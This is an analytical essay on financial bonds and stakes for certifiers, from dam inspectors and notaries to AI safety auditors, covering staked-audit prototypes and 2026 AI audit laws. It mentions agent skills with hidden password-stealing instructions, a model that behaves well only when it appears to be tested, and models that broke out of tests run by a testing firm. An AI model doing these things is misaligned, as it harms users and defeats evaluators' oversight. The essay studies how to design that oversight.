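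Prosecutors allege that Vale executives pressed a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign "or risk losing the contract" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm*). They also say that Vale had replaced a more reluctant inspection firm with one that would sign, one of several such replacements (Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*). If these allegations are true, TÜV SÜD had good reason to believe it could lose the contract.

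TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It told TNOnline (*Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*) that the dam was stable when the declarations were issued, that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says that the German parent company had no part in issuing the declarations and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse.

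In the civil case in Munich, 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims, along with two municipalities, are seeking more than €600 million. The case started in 2019. The court has to apply Brazilian law, so it spent three days in May 2026 questioning an expert on that law. It scheduled three TÜV SÜD engineers to testify on 2, 3 and 10 December 2026. A judgment isn't expected until 2027, eight years after the collapse, and no court has yet ordered TÜV SÜD to pay the claimants anything.

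Criminal cases have been slow too. Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD in January 2020 (Agência Brasil, 2020). German prosecutors expected to finish investigating by the end of 2026 or early 2027 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*), and a ten-year time limit could end the case there. The quickest penalty was a loss of licence, when a Brazilian court banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country.

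Unlike in the PIP case, a bond might have affected a deliberate decision here, if the prosecutors are right about the emails. But the threat of a €600 million claim didn't stop the firm from signing. Dams with thin margins can stand for years, and if the dam stands, nobody may ever question the certificate. If the firm thought there was a 1 per cent chance of a collapse and a 50 per cent chance of losing the lawsuit after one, its expected loss from signing would be €3 million. A €10 million bond forfeited in the same circumstances would add only €50,000 to that.

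Now suppose an independent engineer repeats one stability calculation in five, chosen at random, and the firm forfeits the €10 million if it has knowingly used an unsound method. If repeating the calculation is certain to expose the problem, the bond adds €2 million to the expected loss, 40 times as much as before. This backcheck could also happen before anyone died, and the next inspector Vale approached would have the same reason to refuse, since it would face backchecks too.

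A backcheck has to happen while the evidence still exists. Two days after the collapse, a TÜV SÜD employee reassured his boss about three other dams the firm had certified. He wrote that the collapse had affected all three, apparently meaning that nobody could now check the work.

The €10 million would pay each of the 1,456 people suing less than €7,000. A bond covering the whole claim would have to be 60 times as large, and few inspection firms could post one that size for every dam they certify.

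### Bonds for officials and notaries

The person who signs a certificate may gain more from the client's goodwill than their firm as a whole does, so some American laws require that person to be bonded.

Notaries are the most familiar bonded officials. A notary confirms that the person signing a document is who they claim to be. California requires every notary to post a $15,000 surety bond, Texas $10,000 and Florida $7,500, while New York requires no bond. The notary typically pays the surety a premium of tens of dollars for a term of several years. Anyone who loses money through a notary's misconduct can claim on the bond.

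These bonds are small compared with the fraud a notary can make possible. If a notary notarizes a forged signature on the deed to a $500,000 house, a $15,000 bond covers 3 per cent of the loss. The notary is usually liable for the rest, but may be unable to pay it. The premium is also too low to pay for a serious check on each applicant, so the surety does little to keep out dishonest ones.

A notary's bond has a fairly clear trigger because the signer either appeared with proper identification or didn't, and many notaries keep a journal that helps settle which. A clever forgery might fool an honest notary, but there is less to dispute than with a stability calculation.

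Bonds for public officials mostly protect money and the faithful performance of set duties. A Texas sheriff's bond is between $5,000 and $30,000, while a county treasurer's can be as high as $500,000 because treasurers handle more money. Missing money can be found by counting, but poor judgement in approving a bad contract is much harder to prove, so a bond is less useful there.

There seems to be no good study of whether official or notary bonds improve behaviour. A study could start by comparing states, but states with larger bonds may also train and supervise their notaries differently. The United States government stopped bonding its own employees in 1972 and has covered the losses itself since. That suggests Congress didn't think the bonds were preventing much theft, though it doesn't show how much they prevented.

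### Pay that risk and compliance staff can lose

Banks put employees' pay at risk by deferring part of their bonuses. European Union rules require banks to hold back at least 40 per cent of the bonuses of staff who can expose the bank to serious risk, generally for four or five years, and at least 60 per cent of especially large bonuses. The bank can cancel the unpaid part (malus) or reclaim money it has already paid (clawback). These rules cover senior risk and compliance officers as well as traders.

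Oversight staff, however, need different pay terms from traders. Deferring a trader's bonus gives losses time to appear. But a compliance officer whose bonus depends on the bank's profits loses money if she blocks a profitable deal, even if the bonus is deferred. EU rules therefore require banks to pay oversight staff according to the objectives of their own jobs, not the results of the businesses they oversee.

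Shares are a particular problem. Suppose a compliance officer has $1 million of her bank's shares and discovers a fraud. If she reports it, the share price falls by 20 per cent and she loses $200,000. If she says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else exposes the fraud, in which case the price falls by 40 per cent. Her expected loss from saying nothing is $40,000, so the shares give her a reason to keep quiet.

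Clawback might not be enough to change this. If the bank reclaimed $500,000 of past bonuses on discovering that she had known, her expected loss from silence would rise to $90,000, still less than the $200,000 that reporting costs her. But if the bank had paid her in cash instead of shares, reporting would cost her nothing under these assumptions, and silence would cost $50,000. Removing her stake in the share price does more than adding the clawback.

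Deferred cash can create a similar conflict if it is only a promise from the bank. An officer who is owed $500,000 may hesitate to report something that could bankrupt her employer, because she would have to claim the money alongside the other creditors. An independent trustee could hold the money instead. Someone outside the chain of command should also decide whether she forfeits it, since a chief executive with that power could use it to punish her for being strict.

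### The effect of bonds on Texas oil producers

The best measurement of how compulsory bonds affect firms comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that oil and salt water don't leak into the ground. A small company can instead take the profits, go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. This is the judgment-proof problem. Texas made it easier for companies to do this by letting many producers pay a small annual fee instead of posting a bond.

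In the early 2000s Texas began to require a bond or similar security from all oil and gas producers. Producers could cover all their wells with $25,000 if they had up to ten, $50,000 if they had up to 99, and $250,000 if they had more. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the state's records to study the effects of the requirement.

Small producers' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. An earlier version of the study found that about 5 per cent of producers, mostly small ones, left the market immediately, and that those who left were more likely to have poor environmental records. Larger companies with better records took over most of their oil production. Some wells stopped producing, but their full cost to society was greater than the value of their oil.

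The Texas evidence is much better than anything on notaries, because it shows a bond requirement changing how firms behaved. Most people in the smoking trials refused to put down a deposit, which raises the worry that bonds will drive participants away. In Texas, losing some firms was part of the benefit, because those that left tended to be the ones that caused the most damage.

A bond on a certifier's judgement would work less well. An inspector can see whether a well has been plugged and find out what plugging it would cost, so a careful producer has little reason to fear wrongful forfeiture. A certifier can do everything properly and still approve a dam that collapses, or a carbon project whose developer has lied. A bond that is forfeited after every bad outcome drives away careful certifiers as well as careless ones. Limiting forfeiture to negligence means someone has to define negligence,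 and the UN's attempt stalled at that step.

The oil producer can also avoid forfeiture by plugging the well, which is what the state wants. A certifier's surest way to avoid forfeiture is to report defensively, which would have saved lives at Brumadinho but would also close many safe dams.

Finally, the oil producers' bonds could be fairly small because their customers weren't paying them to leave wells unplugged, whereas a certifier's customer may be paying for the approval that the bond is meant to discourage. A $25,000 bond that makes a small oil company behave better would matter very little to an inspector who stands to lose a mining company's business.

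## Models and prototypes of staked AI auditors

Researchers have begun to design stakes for AI auditors, but nearly all the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a model with no deposit to examine how a government should pay private auditors of AI companies when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

### Paying auditors unless they miss something

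The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that makes every company use an auditor. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a careless one never does. Careful work leaves the auditor 1 unit of money worse off than careless work, so without government help, auditors choose to be careless.

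The companies race each other to market. A company that skips precautions develops its product 1.5 times as fast, but risks a disaster that would make it lose its winnings. If an auditor catches the company, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. Companies see how careful their auditor is before they choose, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is careful. Bova et al. focus on cases where each company gains by skipping precautions, although the companies would be better off overall if none did.

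The government has 1.2 units to offer for each company audited. It can pay this as a bounty to auditors who catch an unsafe company. Or it can pay every auditor and take the money back from any that turns out to have missed one. The model's payoffs give these average profits for the auditor:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Forfeitable payment, careful auditor | Forfeitable payment, careless auditor |
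|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

(The −0.57 comes from multiplying 1.2 by 0.6 squared and subtracting 1. The square is presumably there because companies compete in pairs and the auditor has to catch both.)

With the bounty, a careless auditor earns more than a careful one in every row. A bigger bounty would help only briefly. With a bounty of 2 units, a careful auditor would make a profit of 0.2 from companies that are always unsafe. But those companies would learn to behave whenever a careful auditor was around, so the auditor would have nobody to catch and would stop paying for good tests. This is a serious problem for Becker and Stigler's idea of rewarding enforcers for success, because an auditor that deters all misconduct never earns a bounty. Bova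 et al. add that auditors who find too few real violations might invent some.

The forfeitable payment, which Bova et al. call a "Vigilant Incentive", does better because a careful auditor in the bottom row makes 0.2 and a careless one makes nothing, so auditors invest in testing and the companies behave. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work, which is 1 unit. It has to be larger if careless auditors sometimes catch unsafe companies too. If they caught half, the minimum would be 1.33 units.

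Auditors and companies in the model copy peers who earn more and occasionally try something new, rather than calculating their best strategy, which is why Bova et al. call it an evolutionary game. Behaviour can therefore drift. If companies come to always develop safely, a careless auditor earns 1.2 units and a careful one only 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe development returns. The forfeitable payment reduces unsafe development in the model but doesn't end it. Mixing it with bounties is worse, and paying a fifth of the money as bounties is enough to destabilise the system.

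Like the accuracy pay in Gujarat, the payment is a forfeitable stake even though the auditor deposits nothing. But the auditor can't lose more than the payment.

### When misses stay hidden

In the bottom row of the table, the careless auditor loses its payment every time. The model therefore assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed an unsafe company.

Suppose the government catches careless work only one time in ten. The careless auditor then keeps 1.08 units on average, while the careful one still makes 0.2. For careful work to pay better, the government would have to raise the payment from just over 1 unit to more than 10, because a tenth of the payment now has to cover the extra cost of careful work. This is the same as the bond-size condition, except that the money at stake comes from the government instead of the auditor.

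Bova et al. accept that the government must monitor AI incidents and know enough about the latest systems to check on auditors. This would be hard for a government that is hiring auditors partly because it lacks this knowledge.

The model leaves out bribery as well. Bova et al. acknowledge that a company might reward an auditor for approving its system, and that such rewards could exceed anything the government offers if the prize for being first to market is large. They also assume that careless auditors don't mind whether they stay in the business, so the model can't show how many firms would refuse to work on these terms.

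The payments reduced risk less when Bova et al. cut the number of companies in the model from 50 to about 10. In reality, only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Cutting the number of auditors made no difference, but the auditors in the model don't compete with each other for clients.

Bova et al. also modelled fines for auditors that fail to prevent a disaster. A large enough fine got rid of careless auditors except where the risks were very low. They warn that if careful auditors could expect large fines too, there might be no auditors left.

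### Slashing auditors who disagree

In the model, the government decides whether an auditor missed something, but several prototypes leave that decision to a vote among auditors. These prototypes use blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers, with rules that can automatically confiscate a deposit, a penalty called slashing.

In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a system for checking the reasoning a language model writes out before answering. The system splits the reasoning into segments and sends each segment to computer programs, other language models or human experts, depending on how hard it is to check. Auditors submit encrypted votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy each other. A segment passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the stake approve it.

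A human auditor who votes with the consensus earns a reward. One who votes against it may lose part of their stake, with a probability that depends on their reputation r, a number between 0 and 1:

chance of slashing = p_min + (p_max − p_min) × (1 − r)

In the paper's example, p_min is 0.2 and p_max is 0.5. An auditor with a perfect reputation who disagrees with the consensus therefore has a 20 per cent chance of being slashed, and one with a reputation of 0.8 has a 26 per cent chance. After each vote, the system multiplies the old reputation by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the auditor agreed with the consensus.

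The reward in the example is 6 and the slash is 8. An honest expert who agrees with the consensus 70 per cent of the time earns, with a perfect reputation,

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.72

per segment on average. (Huang and colleagues give 3.0 for an auditor with a high reputation, but they use a 50 per cent chance of slashing, which is the formula's value for a reputation of zero.) A malicious auditor whose votes always count as wrong loses 4 per segment. Over a day of 1,440 segments, Huang and colleagues put the malicious auditor's chance of breaking even below 1 in 10²⁷.

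Under these payoffs, TRUST punishes sabotage much better than laziness. Those odds apply to auditors who vote wrongly every time, which few bad auditors would do. An auditor who tosses a coin agrees with the consensus half the time. Even with a reputation of zero, they would earn an average of 3 per segment from rewards and lose 2 to slashing, for a profit of 1 with no work. An auditor who approves everything without reading it would agree with the consensus more often than the honest expert if more than 70 per cent of segments passed, and so would earn more.

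### When the dissenter is right

TRUST counts a vote as incorrect if it disagrees with the consensus. This works if the majority is usually right. If five auditors are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But if they all rely on the same test, five auditors are no better than one at catching problems the test misses.

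Suppose five evaluators use this rule to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. Four run the standard tests and find nothing. The fifth tries something unusual and discovers that the model behaves well only when it appears to be under test. If she reports this, she is outvoted four to one. Even with a perfect reputation, she can expect to lose 1.6, whereas approving the model would have earned her 6. Her reputation also falls to 0.9, which raises her chance of being slashed to 23 per cent the next time she disagrees.

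If an evaluator forfeits her bond for disagreeing with the majority, and she cares only about money, she should vote for whatever she expects most of the others to say. Hiding the votes doesn't prevent this, since she can guess that the others ran the standard tests. A safety evaluation needs the opposite, because the most valuable finding is often one that nobody else has made. Such a bond can therefore make a group of evaluators less honest than they would be without one.

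The system sends disputes to human experts, who might rule in her favour. But Huang and colleagues assume these experts are wrong about 30 per cent of the time on the difficult questions they get, so an appeal would often fail.

### Punishing approval after a second look

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a system called SIGIL. A "skill" is a package of instructions and software that an AI agent can download, for example to send emails. Some skills contain hidden instructions to steal passwords. In SIGIL, at least five auditors stake money and vote on each skill before anyone can use it. Votes are weighted by reputation, and in the suggested setting a skill needs 60 per cent of the weighted vote.

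SIGIL immediately slashes everyone on the losing side by twice the standard reward. If someone later produces evidence that an approved skill is malicious, this triggers a re-audit, and if the re-audit reverses the verdict, SIGIL slashes the auditors who approved the skill. The person who brought the evidence gets 30 per cent of that money, the auditors who voted against the skill share 40 per cent, and the system's treasury keeps the rest.

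Suppose the standard reward is $100 and four auditors approve a malicious skill while one objects. The objector immediately loses $200. If a re-audit reverses the decision, the four approvers lose a total of $800 and the objector receives $320, ending up $120 ahead. If the original vote was three to two, the approvers lose $600 and each objector receives $120, so each is still $80 down despite being right. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that honest dissenters may not get all their money back, and also offer them a reputation bonus.

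Objecting also pays only if the dissenter expects a re-audit. In the four-to-one case, a dissenter who is certain the skill is malicious, but sees only a 10 per cent chance that anyone will prove it, loses an average of $168 by objecting. If she has the highest reputation and approves the skill with the others, she gains an average of $80, after allowing for the chance of being slashed later. Leaving aside the effect on her reputation, objecting pays better only if the chance of a reversal is above about 58 per cent. SIGIL therefore rewards a correct dissenter only when somebody is likely to find the evidence, and it would be better not to slash her until others have had time to look for it.

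The system also gives a new auditor only a tenth of the full reward for agreeing with the majority, while charging it the full penalty for disagreeing. At first, the auditor has to agree about 95 per cent of the time to break even, though its pay rises with its reputation. This makes it expensive to flood the system with fake auditors, but also discourages honest new ones.

Shen and colleagues also tested raising the penalty from two to four times the reward. At the higher penalty, an auditor that was right 80 per cent of the time lost about 65 credits over 600 simulated rounds. An auditor that accurate could still be useful to a committee, but it would stop taking part, so a regulator might not notice this harm from wrongful forfeiture.

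SIGIL also requires auditors who see confidential skills to post a separate bond, which they forfeit if they leak the contents. However, identifying the leaker is hard when several auditors have seen the same file. The same problem could arise with AI evaluators who get access to a developer's unreleased model.

### What the SIGIL tests measured

Shen and colleagues built working software and ran its registry on several systems, including an Ethereum test network. They also collected 1,079 real skills and tested six methods of detecting malicious ones. A vote among the six methods was right 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the best single method. These figures may be too high because some of the methods are scanners, and the researchers had also used scanners to help choose and label the skills.

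That experiment measured how well the detection methods work together. It had no auditors who could gain by lying, so it can't show whether stakes make auditors honest. Shen and colleagues addressed that question with game theory and a simulation of 20 auditors. After 600 rounds, honest auditors who started with 100 credits had about 189, while those who voted wrongly most of the time had none. Auditors who voted wrongly half the time had about 35.

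The result that honesty is profitable follows largely from the set-up. Fifteen of the 20 auditors were honest, and each correct vote earned 0.56 credits while each wrong one lost 1.12. The game theory assumes that all the other auditors vote truthfully, so the majority is always right and a briber has only one auditor to corrupt. Neither test covers the case where most auditors make the same honest mistake.

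### How often to check

Re-audits deter carelessness only if they happen often enough. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off in a system for sharing the revenue from AI-generated images. The firms that post stakes in this system sell computing power rather than audits, and they can cheat by skipping some of the work.

Let S be the stake and R the revenue from a job. Cheating saves the provider a share δ of its costs, which are a share η of revenue. Someone audits the job with probability p, and a provider caught cheating loses the revenue and a share γ of the stake. Leaving out reputation, honesty pays if

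S/R > (1/γ) × (δη/p − 1)

If a provider's costs are 60 per cent of revenue, cheating saves 80 per cent of those costs, and a provider caught cheating loses its whole stake, a 10 per cent audit rate requires a stake of 3.8 times revenue. The required stake rises to 8.6 times revenue at a 5 per cent audit rate and 47 times at 1 per cent. It can be smaller if a caught provider also loses future business.

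Shi and colleagues then varied the costs and savings at random to see how often a given stake would be large enough. With audit rates below 5 per cent, even a stake of 15 times revenue was large enough in fewer than 99 per cent of cases. They call this an "ungovernable threshold", but 15 times revenue was the largest stake they tried, and their own formula gives a sufficient stake for any audit rate above zero. The simulation shows only that, as audits become rarer, the required stake soon exceeds what most firms could post, which is a practical limit that depends on how rich the firms are.

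The paper's exact percentages may be unreliable. For a 10 per cent audit rate and a stake of seven times revenue, it gives the chance that the stake is sufficient as about 96 per cent in one place and above 99.9 per cent in another.

In a further simulation, 100 providers learned from experience over 500 rounds. With no audits or stakes, 1.2 per cent of their choices were honest by the end. Auditing every job raised this to 98.8 per cent. Auditing a tenth of jobs, with a stake, gave 89.1 per cent, and adding a reputation that affected future income raised it to 95.7 per cent. The simulated providers responded only to payoffs, so real firms could behave better or worse.

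### Repeating a calculation or judging a danger

Auditing computing work is easier than auditing AI safety because the auditor can redo the work and compare the results. The comparison is still difficult, since the same AI model can give slightly different answers on different chips. EigenAI, a service from the blockchain company Eigen Labs, avoids this problem by fixing the hardware and software so that the same request always produces exactly the same output. Anyone who suspects an operator of cheating can ask for the request to be run again, and the operator can lose its stake if the two outputs differ.

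This works like a backcheck in Gujarat, except that the checker looks for an exact match, so no one has to vote on who was right.

An AI safety evaluator's work could be partly checked in this way. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with weapons. If the evaluator kept the requests, the settings and the model's answers, and the developer kept that version of the model, another firm could repeat the test. A large discrepancy would suggest that the evaluator had made up its results. Requiring it to forfeit a bond in that case would pose little risk to honest firms.

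The same check can't establish whether those 1,000 requests were the right ones. A reproducible test can still miss the question that would have revealed the danger, and experts can disagree about how alarming the same answers are. A bond against fabrication also wouldn't stop an evaluator from honestly running a test it knows is too easy.

### Forfeitures on live systems

Ethereum, the blockchain behind the cryptocurrency ether, is the best-known example of slashing with real money. Its validators, who confirm transactions, each deposit at least 32 ether and lose some of it if they sign two contradictory messages. The signatures prove the offence, so no tribunal is needed.

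By late 2025, Ethereum had slashed only a few hundred of its more than one million validators. Most cases seem to have been accidents, typically an operator mistakenly running the same validator on two machines. The low number could reflect strong deterrence or how little there is to gain from cheating, and nobody can tell which from the count alone. The accidents show that even a perfectly clear rule will mostly catch careless people if few people are trying to break it. Ethereum reduces this problem by making the penalty larger when many validators are slashed at about the same time, since that looks more like an attack.

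Reviewers of smart contracts, the programs that run on blockchains, do work closer to an AI evaluator's, because they look for flaws in software before its owner releases it. Sherlock, a firm that organises such reviews, has backed some of them with a pool of money that investors stake in return for income. In 2023, hackers took about $197 million from the lending platform Euler through a flaw that a Sherlock review had missed, and Sherlock approved a claim of $4.5 million.

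A theft on that scale leaves little doubt that the review missed something, so the claim is much easier to settle than one about a model that might be dangerous. But the money came from the pool's investors, who hadn't reviewed the code. There seems to be no public count of how often staked reviewers have lost their own money, or how many disputed the loss.

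## What AI safety evaluators can lose today

Evaluators of frontier AI models, the most advanced ones, don't seem to stake money on their reports in the way these prototypes require. They have other things to lose, which depend largely on who pays them.

### Who tests the models and who pays

Governments do some of the testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading developers' models at taxpayers' expense. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release, PPC Land reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026).

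While testing is voluntary, a government institute needs a developer's cooperation, even though it doesn't need the developer's next contract. If it criticises one model harshly, the developer might give it less time with the next. After a careless report, the institute could lose its funding or its director could lose their job, but it probably wouldn't have to pay much in damages. American federal law, for example, generally bars misrepresentation claims against the government. A bond would also do little to deter carelessness, because the institute would be forfeiting taxpayers' money.

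METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, relies mainly on donations. It has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It would therefore gain little money from a lenient report, and could lose its donors and its reputation among researchers.

Many non-profits couldn't post a large bond. Suppose one spends $15 million a year and has $7.5 million in reserves. The $30 million stake in the earlier worked example is four times those reserves. A surety would normally ask the owners to promise repayment, but a non-profit has no owners. The surety would probably want collateral instead, but donors may have required the non-profit to spend their money on research. A rich donor could guarantee the bond, but the donor would bear the loss, like the investors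 who backed Sherlock's code reviews.

Commercial testers paid by developers, such as Irregular, can lose future contracts and may owe damages if they break the current one. Outsiders usually can't tell how much they could owe, because developers typically grant access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Service contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees it received. Under that limit, a tester that earned $200,000 for a report would risk at most $200,000 in damages, even if a false pass brought it $3 million of later work. Only the developer could claim damages under the contract, and it has little reason to sue over a report that was too favorable.

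These contracts also usually forbid testers from disclosing confidential information. A tester might therefore risk more by revealing that a published report was misleading than by having written it.

An evaluator can also work inside a developer's company, where it may see unreleased models and overhear arguments about whether they are safe. It can lose this access for filing a good report as well as a bad one. Its staff may also hope for jobs with the developer, so having another organisation pay their salaries would remove only part of the conflict of interest.

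People harmed by a model could try to sue its evaluator, but American courts have limited such claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue auditors for negligence because it feared exposing auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts have been more willing to allow claims for physical injuries. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in a pair of shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An AI evaluator might therefore face less legal risk from a model that causes financial losses than from one that injures people.

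### What the new laws require

As of early October 2026, neither Illinois nor California required AI auditors to post a bond or buy insurance, although both states had recently enacted AI laws. The governor of Illinois signed a law regulating frontier developers in July (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). California's governor signed two bills on AI evaluators in September, according to CIO Dive.

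| Law or agreement | Must developers hire an outside evaluator? | Bond or insurance required of the evaluator | Penalty for a bad evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large ones, every year from 2028 | Neither | None in the Act itself |
| California AB 1405 | No | Neither | Removal from a state registry, from 2029 |
| California SB 813 | No | Neither | Loss of a state designation |
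| Connecticut's pilot | No | Neither appears in the legislature's summary | Presumably loss of approval |
| EU AI Act | For some high-risk systems | Insurance, unless the state accepts liability | Fines and loss of authorisation |
| White House accord | They promise to | None announced | None announced |

In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules, which include publishing and following a safety framework, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is dangerous.

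The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It also forbids the developer from making payment depend on the audit's results. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence".

In the Senate's version, a developer that skips the audit can owe up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers. The lead auditor has to sign the report but owes nothing under the Act if it is false. The Act leaves other laws in place, so an auditor could still be sued for fraud or negligence.

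The rule on payment wouldn't necessarily prevent a stake, because an auditor that forfeits a bond for a false report loses money for being inaccurate, whichever result it reported. But if the developer held the auditor's $1 million deposit, the auditor would have a financial interest in the developer, which the Act seems to forbid, so an independent body would have to hold the money.

It might also be hard to prove that an Illinois auditor was careless. The developer sends the state a redacted report, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full one. The Senate's version also lets developers restrict what auditors copy, keep or write down. The attorney general could presumably demand more evidence in a lawsuit, but some of it may no longer exist. This makes a careless auditor less likely to be caught, and it may also leave a careful auditor without notes to defend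 itself.

California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for at least ten years and describe anything they couldn't examine, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and the auditor can't punish an employee for doing so. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer it to the attorney general.

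The law also requires auditors to be independent. They can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An auditor's employee who had an important role in the relevant work at the client must wait 12 months before auditing it.

Registration works as a stake only if losing it costs the auditor money. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls needed to comply with California law must be registered. A voluntary test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may not count as such an audit, so an evaluator that lost its registration could still sell those tests. Registration will become more valuable if California later requires developers to get audits.

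SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", evaluators that have shown expertise in judging AI risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. By 2028 a state agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency is to consider factors including false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

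An early draft would have made this designation much more valuable. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the draft would have given a certified developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence. The presumption would have given certifiers more income to lose, but developers would also have paid more for a lenient certificate, and a bad certificate would have done more harm to people who later sued.

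Connecticut's consumer-protection department can approve up to five verification organisations for its pilot (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, which promotes the model, calls the scheme voluntary, and the compliance company BABL AI says it starts on 1 July 2027. The state also requires an evaluation of the pilot. With so few organisations, that evaluation is unlikely to show whether any particular penalty makes evaluators more careful, but it could record how often they find problems and whether developers avoid the strict evaluators.

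The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stake. Some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones and AI in medical devices, need approval from a notified body, a certifier like TÜV Rheinland in the breast implant case. Notified bodies must have "appropriate" liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability, but the Act sets no minimum amount. They can also be fined for breaking their main duties, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small firms).

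The fines put more of notified bodies' own money at risk than the insurance does. But notified bodies don't certify general-purpose models as such, so the insurance duty doesn't cover a firm that tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised in a White House accord with no legal force to have an independent auditor or evaluator check their safeguards and report to a board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A board committee may be a better client than a manager whose bonus depends on the release, but the company still chooses the evaluator. The signatories said it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

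### Who should choose the evaluator

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for outside oversight of auditors, clear liability rules, and standard contract terms so that a developer can't shop around for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on clients. Gujarat's central pool is one such arrangement. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that evaluate AI or insure against its risks, so they know the field but would also gain from more auditing.

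Their proposal can help decide when an evaluator should forfeit a stake. It sets out four levels of assurance, though they say nobody can yet do audits at the top two. At the lowest level, the auditor depends heavily on what the developer tells it, so it shouldn't lose its bond because a developer lied convincingly, unless it ignored warning signs. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer. An auditor that claimed this level should lose its bond if the developer did seriously deceive it, because it had vouched that this hadn't happened.

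The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against letting developers choose and pay their certifiers. If several certifiers compete for the same few developers, a lenient one may win the work. The essay discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. An organisation that lost its licence would lose valuable business, because the law would guarantee demand for the service, but a developer could still reward leniency with repeat business.

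The Institute would make developers buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would then have its own capital at risk and a reason to find out how dangerous the model is. Joshua Ronen's proposal for financial auditors used the same idea.

However, an insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. If a model caused $10 billion of damage and the policy covered $500 million, the insurer would pay no more than it would for $500 million of damage. As with Ronen's scheme, the insurer must also be able to price the losses, which is easier for data breaches and faulty software than for disasters with no precedent.

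Governments could also do the most sensitive tests themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine areas, including aviation, finance and nuclear cybersecurity. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could still audit a company's management and test models from the outside, under public supervision. In a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US, the public body might need hundreds of employees.

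Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the client to be lenient so the client will rehire them, whereas auditors chosen by a public body have a reason to do good work. Their study describes how other industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement catches more problems. A government can also have reasons to be lenient. At the accord's signing, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." A government that believes this may not want its own institute to delay a release.

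### What a bond would have done in the Irregular case

Developers including Meta and Google linked their models' break-ins in 2026 to Irregular's tests. A bond could have covered these incidents in several ways.

The simplest trigger for forfeiture would be any escape from a test. The organisations that the models broke into could prove it from their own records, without having to show whose fault it was. But Anthropic spoke of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and under this rule Irregular would pay even if a client had given it the wrong instructions. Testers would also have a reason to avoid the hardest tests, which may reveal the most about a model.

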